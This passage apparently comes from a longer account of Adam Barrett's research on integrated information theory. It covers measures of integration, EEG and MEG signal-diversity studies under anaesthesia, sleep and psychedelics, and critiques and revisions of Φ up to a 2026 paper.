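Mediano, Seth and Barrett then generated many random networks and plotted each measure against the average correlation between nodes. Integrated synergy, decoder-based Φ, geometric Φ and causal density peaked at intermediate correlation, as a measure of balance should. Whole-minus-sum Φ mostly declined and stochastic interaction mostly rose. They recommended integrated synergy, decoder-based Φ and causal density for further development, and found the measure Barrett and Seth had proposed in 2011 among the least satisfactory. These verdicts apply to small linear systems and depend on the researchers' view of how a good measure should behave.

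Integrated information decomposition later explained much of the disagreement. Mediano and colleagues worked out how four of the measures respond to each atom. When one element copies the other, whole-minus-sum Φ, geometric Φ and causal density are positive, but integrated synergy is zero. When the elements preserve only whether they match, whole-minus-sum Φ and integrated synergy are positive, and the other two are zero. The measures therefore capture different quantities and would still disagree with more data.

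Standard information theory and partial information decomposition supply only fifteen equations for the framework's sixteen atoms, so researchers have to add a definition of redundancy, and they have not agreed on one. *Decomposing past and future*, a 2023 paper, uses a different definition from either of the two that Mediano and colleagues used. Those two gave closely matching values of Φ_R across 1,053 datasets from biology, physics, social science and simulation, with a correlation of 0.95, but other definitions might not agree. The explanation of negative values does not depend on the definition chosen, because it follows from the structure of the decomposition.

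Neuroscientists have begun to use the method, for instance in *Convergent transcriptomic and connectomic controllers of information integration and its anaesthetic breakdown*, a January 2026 study of anaesthesia in several mammals. Another limitation for brain data is that the method compares only two moments. In a Markovian system, two moments capture all the information that passes from past to future, but recordings that miss part of the brain's activity are usually not Markovian, and some of their information may depend on a longer history.

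## Brain recordings and his judgement of integrated information theory

Simulations can show how a measure behaves in a small network, but testing whether it follows changes in consciousness requires recordings from people. Schartner studied this question in his doctorate, from 2013 to 2016. He and Barrett measured signal diversity, which is how varied a brain recording is, rather than integrated information.

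The approach came from the perturbational complexity index (PCI), which Casali, Massimini and colleagues introduced in 2013. To calculate it, researchers stimulate the brain with a magnetic pulse, record the response with electrodes on the scalp (EEG), and measure how much a computer can compress the result. In a conscious person the response spreads widely and differs from place to place, so it compresses poorly. In deep sleep or under anaesthesia it is more uniform and stays near the site of the pulse. Schartner and Barrett wanted to know whether the brain's spontaneous activity, which is much easier to record, would also distinguish these states.

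### Anaesthesia, sleep and psychedelic drugs

Their main measure was Lempel-Ziv complexity. For each electrode, they marked a moment as 1 if the signal's amplitude was above its average and 0 otherwise. They joined the marks from all the electrodes into one long string and counted the distinct patterns that a compression algorithm found in it. They then divided this count by the count for the same string in random order, so that pure noise scores 1. Two other measures tracked how much the set of active electrodes, and the set of synchronised electrodes, varied over time.

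Schartner, Seth and colleagues (2015), in *Complexity of Multi-Dimensional Spontaneous EEG Decreases during Propofol Induced General Anaesthesia*, applied the three measures to recordings of seven healthy people before, during and after anaesthesia. The main analysis used 25 of the 256 recording electrodes, spread evenly over the scalp. All three measures were lower in every participant during unconsciousness than during waking rest. The team counted a difference as large if it exceeded 0.8 standard deviations. The drop was large in six of the seven participants for Lempel-Ziv complexity and the variety of active electrodes, and in five for the variety of synchronised electrodes. For each measure, a single threshold separated waking from unconsciousness in all seven people.

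The strength of slow brain waves separated those two states as well as the new measures did. Lempel-Ziv complexity did better at distinguishing waking from mild sedation. The fall in diversity remained after Schartner and colleagues corrected for changes in the strength of different brain rhythms, so slow waves alone do not explain it.

Schartner, Pigorini and colleagues (2017) studied sleep in *Global and local complexity of intracranial EEG decreases during NREM sleep*, using electrodes inside the brains of ten people with epilepsy. Across widely spaced electrodes, all three measures fell substantially in every participant during non-REM sleep early in the night. They partly recovered in non-REM sleep later in the night, and were close to their waking values in REM sleep, when vivid dreams are most common. A dreaming person is unresponsive but still has experiences, so diversity seems to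 follow experience more closely than it follows responsiveness.

In the third study, *Increased spontaneous MEG signal diversity*, Schartner, Carhart-Harris and colleagues (2017) looked for an increase in signal diversity above the normal waking level. They re-analysed three experiments in which volunteers had received a placebo and either psilocybin, ketamine or LSD. The recordings used magnetoencephalography (MEG), which detects magnetic fields from brain activity. The clearest increases were in the Lempel-Ziv complexity of single brain regions over time. In this study, the team counted changes above 0.7 standard deviations as large.

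| Drug | Participants | Higher on the drug than on placebo | Large increase | Group-level p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psilocybin | 14 | 12 | 8 | 0.13 |
| Ketamine | 19 | 17 | 14 | 0.002 |
| LSD | 15 | 15 | 14 | below 0.001 |

The psilocybin result was not statistically significant, although most participants showed an increase. All three drugs also weakened alpha waves, and weakening this regular rhythm can itself make a signal more varied. After correction for changes in brain rhythms, the scores were still higher on the drug in 12, 19 and 14 participants respectively, but the increase was no longer large in any individual. With psilocybin and ketamine, people who reported a more intense overall experience tended to show a larger corrected increase. There was no such pattern with LSD, possibly because the questionnaire asked about the peak of the experience, about two hours before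 the scan.

Schartner and colleagues warned against simply describing the psychedelic state as a higher level of consciousness. Later experiments support that caution. *Increased signal diversity/complexity of spontaneous EEG, but not evoked EEG responses* reported that low doses of ketamine increased spontaneous diversity but not PCI. Another team reported the same for psilocybin in *TMS-EEG and resting-state EEG applied to altered states of consciousness*. The two kinds of measure give similar results for deep sleep and propofol, but evidently respond to different things. In his thesis, *On the relation between complex brain activity and consciousness*, Schartner acknowledged that the spontaneous measures may be less sensitive and specific than PCI, but are quick to compute from existing recordings.

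### Weak and strong IIT

Barrett uses this evidence to support "weak" IIT, a modest version of the theory that keeps only its two starting points, integration and differentiation. On this version, the brain activity behind an experience should be both integrated and varied. In *Integrated information theory* (2019), a talk at a conference in Oxford, he argued for weak IIT as a pillar of a future theory of consciousness. He also said that the current version of strong IIT "should be rejected", because Φ is not well defined and IIT's axioms, the properties every experience is assumed to have, do not lead to a unique formula.

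Mediano, Rosas and colleagues, with Barrett as senior author, developed the distinction between strong and weak IIT in *The strength of weak integrated information theory* (2022). Strong IIT identifies consciousness with exact mathematical quantities in any physical system. Weak IIT is only a search for measurable features of brain activity that correlate with aspects of experience and help to explain them. It is limited to brains, and under it integrated information may be neither necessary nor sufficient for consciousness. Strong IIT takes into account the states a system could enter, while weak IIT uses those the brain actually visits. The 2008 and 2011 measures differ in the same way.

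Mediano and colleagues argued that weak IIT explains the existing findings with fewer assumptions. PCI, for example, falls in deep sleep and anaesthesia, as both versions of the theory would predict, but that result does not require consciousness to be identical to Φ. The findings on signal diversity do not require this either, and they support only half of weak IIT. A recording of many unrelated noise sources would score close to the maximum for diversity, so a high score does not show that brain regions are working together. PCI is better evidence of integration because a response scores highly only if it is both widespread and varied.

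Direct evidence about integration is less consistent. In the rat experiments of *Exploring effects of anesthesia on complexity, differentiation, and integrated information*, the anaesthetics propofol and sevoflurane reduced signal diversity but increased some measures of integrated information. The researchers had expected both to fall. The result does not refute weak IIT, because Barrett's own comparison of measures had already shown that they can move in opposite directions, but it makes it harder to say which observations would refute the theory.

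Leung and Tsuchiya (2023), in *Separating weak integrated information theory into inspired and aspirational approaches*, object that weak IIT arbitrarily keeps information and integration while dropping the rest of the axioms from which IIT derives its mathematics. "Information" might then mean only a message that someone outside the system can read, and "integration" only correlation between parts. They would call PCI "IIT-inspired" and reserve "aspirational-IIT" for work that simplifies the theory's own calculations just enough to apply them to data. The objection has some force, since a successful prediction of weak IIT is little evidence for what is distinctive in IIT. But aspirational-IIT would still have to simplify a quantity that, according to Barrett, has no definite value for a brain.

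### Why Φ has no definite value for a brain

Barrett and Mediano (2019) argued against version 3.0 of integrated information theory in *The Φ measure of integrated information is not well-defined*. They asked whether Φ is a definite quantity at all, whereas earlier critics had mostly complained that it takes too long to compute.

Like the 2008 version, version 3.0 treats all starting states as equally likely. It then requires the probability of each next state given only the present one:

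P(X₀, X₁) = P(X₁ | X₀) × P_u(X₀),

where X₀ and X₁ are the present and next states, and P_u is the equal probability of each starting state. The system's rules fix P(X₁ | X₀) only if it is Markovian. If it has memory, there is no single probability to enter.

Whether a system has memory depends on how one describes it. Suppose a counter runs through 0, 1 and 2 and then starts again. The full description is Markovian because each number determines the next. Suppose instead that the description records only "zero" or "not zero". If the counter is at "not zero", it may stay there (moving from 1 to 2) or return to "zero" (moving from 2 to 0). The present state does not determine which will happen, but the previous one does.

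In IIT, a "graining" is a choice of units, time step and states, and the correct graining is the one with the highest Φ. The search covers every possible graining, so the maximum is undefined if even one has memory. Brains have memory in this sense at many levels, from scalp recordings to the currents through channels in a cell's membrane. Excluding every graining with memory would avoid the problem, but it would also exclude many of the usual descriptions of the brain.

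One might instead treat all possible histories as equally likely. For the counter, this makes 1 and 2 equally probable and gives an answer of one half. Barrett and Mediano gave an example where they think this repair fails. A number moves up or down by 1 at random, and the description records only whether it is above a threshold. A number just above the threshold has an even chance of dropping to it at the next step, while a number further above has no chance. The overall chance therefore depends on how far above the threshold the number is likely to be. But the number can rise without limit, so its possible positions cannot all be equally likely, which is the same problem as with the unbounded voltages in the 2011 paper. The example is less decisive than they suggest, because if positions within a finite range are treated as equally likely, the chance of staying above the threshold approaches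 1 as the range widens. However, IIT has no rule for taking such a limit, and for other systems the limit might not exist.

Barrett and Mediano also objected that version 3.0 needs a measure of distance between states. If units are either on or off, this can be the number of units that differ, but for other units there are several reasonable measures, and the theory doesn't specify which to use. They thought this might be the hardest problem to solve.

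In *The Mathematical Structure of Integrated Information Theory* (2020), Johannes Kleiner and Sean Tull suggested a repair for systems with memory: use the system's entire future path as well as its next state. Barrett and six co-authors replied in *Integrated information theory* (Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues, 2026) that the future path does not supply the history the calculation needs. The calculation includes following one part of the system while assuming nothing about the present state of another. If the system has memory, assigning probabilities to that unknown state does not determine what the first part will do, because its behaviour also depends on the past.

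By then Tononi's group had revised the theory in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2023). Barrett and colleagues argue that the new version has the same problem with memory. They suggest that the only solution may be a formula that uses the structure of the system's present state, without reference to its past or future. That would be a major change, since IIT currently defines consciousness by what a system's mechanisms can do.

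### The electromagnetic field

Barrett had proposed a theory of this kind years earlier. In *An Integration of Integrated Information Theory with Fundamental Physics* (Barrett, 2014), he started from IIT's premise that consciousness is as basic a property of matter as mass or charge. He argued that it must therefore belong to what physics treats as fundamental, which is fields rather than neurons or logic gates. A field is a quantity with a value at every point in space and time, and physicists describe particles as ripples in fields.

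He then asked which field could have the complex structure that consciousness seems to need. The strong and weak nuclear forces barely reach beyond the atomic nucleus. Gravity only attracts, so it cannot form intricate patterns by itself. The fields of matter particles have little structure above the quantum scale, and the Higgs field is almost uniform. The electromagnetic field acts over long distances, attracts and repels, and makes chemistry possible. The brain's electrical signals also produce a richly structured electromagnetic field. Barrett therefore proposed that human consciousness arises from information intrinsic to that field, which neurons sustain.

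An earlier version of IIT assigns one bit of information to a photodiode, a simple light sensor, because it is either on or off. A calculation based on the surrounding field would give a different number, because the electrons in the diode's wire constantly change state and each setting of the diode rules out countless other arrangements of the field. Barrett had no formula for this calculation, so he did not know what the number would be. He speculated that one might use thermodynamic entropy, which he considered a property of the system itself, whereas Shannon entropy measures an observer's uncertainty.

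Other researchers had already linked consciousness to electromagnetic fields. Barrett criticised theories, including Susan Pockett's, in which a person could still report an experience produced by a slab of cortex after the slab's outgoing connections were cut, because its field would transmit the information. He argued that cutting the connections would change the field, since neural and chemical activity generates all of it.

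That reply also makes his proposal hard to test. If the field depends entirely on the activity of neurons, an experiment that changes one changes the other. He admitted that the idea was "rather speculative" and that no instrument can record the brain's field in full detail. He defended it by comparing it to string theory, his former subject, which physicists pursue for its elegance without direct experimental tests. His reasons for leaving that field somewhat weaken the comparison. His later work with Mediano raises another difficulty. A formula based on fields would avoid choosing grainings, but it would still need an objective way to measure differences between states and to decide where one system ends and another begins. The 2026 paper again recommends reformulating IIT in terms of fields, but still offers no formula.

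### The 2026 assessment

The 2026 paper is more sympathetic to IIT than Barrett's earlier criticism might suggest. He wrote it with six colleagues, including Mediano, Barnett and Seth, so its judgements are not his alone. Barrett and his colleagues praise IIT for explaining why visual experience seems spatially extended. In a grid of connected units, groups of neighbouring units overlap in the same pattern as the spots a person can pick out in the visual field. IIT's supporters have similarly linked the flow of time to chains of units connected in one direction. The paper's authors note that no other major theory explains these features, and that neither of IIT's explanations requires a value for Φ.

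They are stricter about measurement. Researchers often say that they have approximated Φ from brain data, but an approximation requires two well-defined quantities and a known limit on the difference between them. Newton's theory of gravity, for instance, approximates a rocket's path under Einstein's theory, and physicists can calculate the largest possible error. Nobody can do this for Φ, because it has no definite value for a brain. PCI and similar measures are therefore only proxies that share some of the properties IIT requires. By this standard, the measures Barrett developed with Seth in 2011 are proxies too. Recent large experiments have not measured Φ either. In its 2025 test of IIT against a rival theory, for example, the Cogitate Consortium examined predictions about where consciousness arises in the brain and how regions connect, but did not use any measure of integrated information.

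The paper also answers a well-known objection. In 2014 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out that a sufficiently large grid of simple logic gates would have an enormous Φ even if every gate were inactive. If Φ is the amount of consciousness, such a grid could be more conscious than a person. Barrett and his co-authors reply that one should describe consciousness by several quantities:

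- the average Φ over a period of time
- how much the contents of experience change over that period
- how complex the structure of the experience is

The inactive grid would score highly only on the first. Its state never changes, and its uniform structure would correspond to an experience of empty space. They conclude that its consciousness would be minimal, however large the grid.

This reply makes the example less absurd by giving up Φ as the sole measure, which is a concession for IIT. Under the theory, Φ is the quantity of consciousness, as the paper acknowledges, so Aaronson was not misreading it. Even with this change, IIT still implies that a grid of inactive gates has some experience, which many people will find implausible.

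Critics also object that IIT implies panpsychism, the view that consciousness exists almost everywhere in matter. According to Barrett and colleagues, the theory divides all of space and time into non-overlapping regions, each with its own experience. Nearly all of these experiences are tiny, and only very complex arrangements of matter have rich ones. They argue that this is no less plausible than the alternatives, since nobody has explained how matter without consciousness could produce it.

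For readers who dislike the word, they suggest calling the minute forms "proto-consciousness", which might also ease worries about granting moral status and rights too widely. Barrett considered a similar term, "potential consciousness", in 2014, but noted that the simplest systems would still have some experience under the theory, whatever it was called, and thought a single word might be more elegant. The same point applies to "proto-consciousness", and a new name cannot settle whether such a system has interests that matter morally. IIT doesn't help much with that question either, because, according to the 2026 paper, it has not yet addressed the capacity for suffering.

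The 2026 paper withdraws one earlier criticism. In 2022 Mediano and colleagues had called IIT logically inconsistent because it treats consciousness as intrinsic to a system but decides whether the system is conscious by comparing it with others that overlap it, a problem the philosopher Hedda Hassel Mørch had raised in 2019. The 2026 paper argues that "intrinsic" need only mean independent of an outside observer's point of view, which allows surrounding matter to make a difference. It leaves open whether anyone can repair the mathematics. A repair would also need a proof that no other formula fits the axioms equally well.

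These papers use photodiodes and logic gates as test cases for IIT. In them, Barrett takes no position on whether AI systems could be conscious or on the risks of AI.
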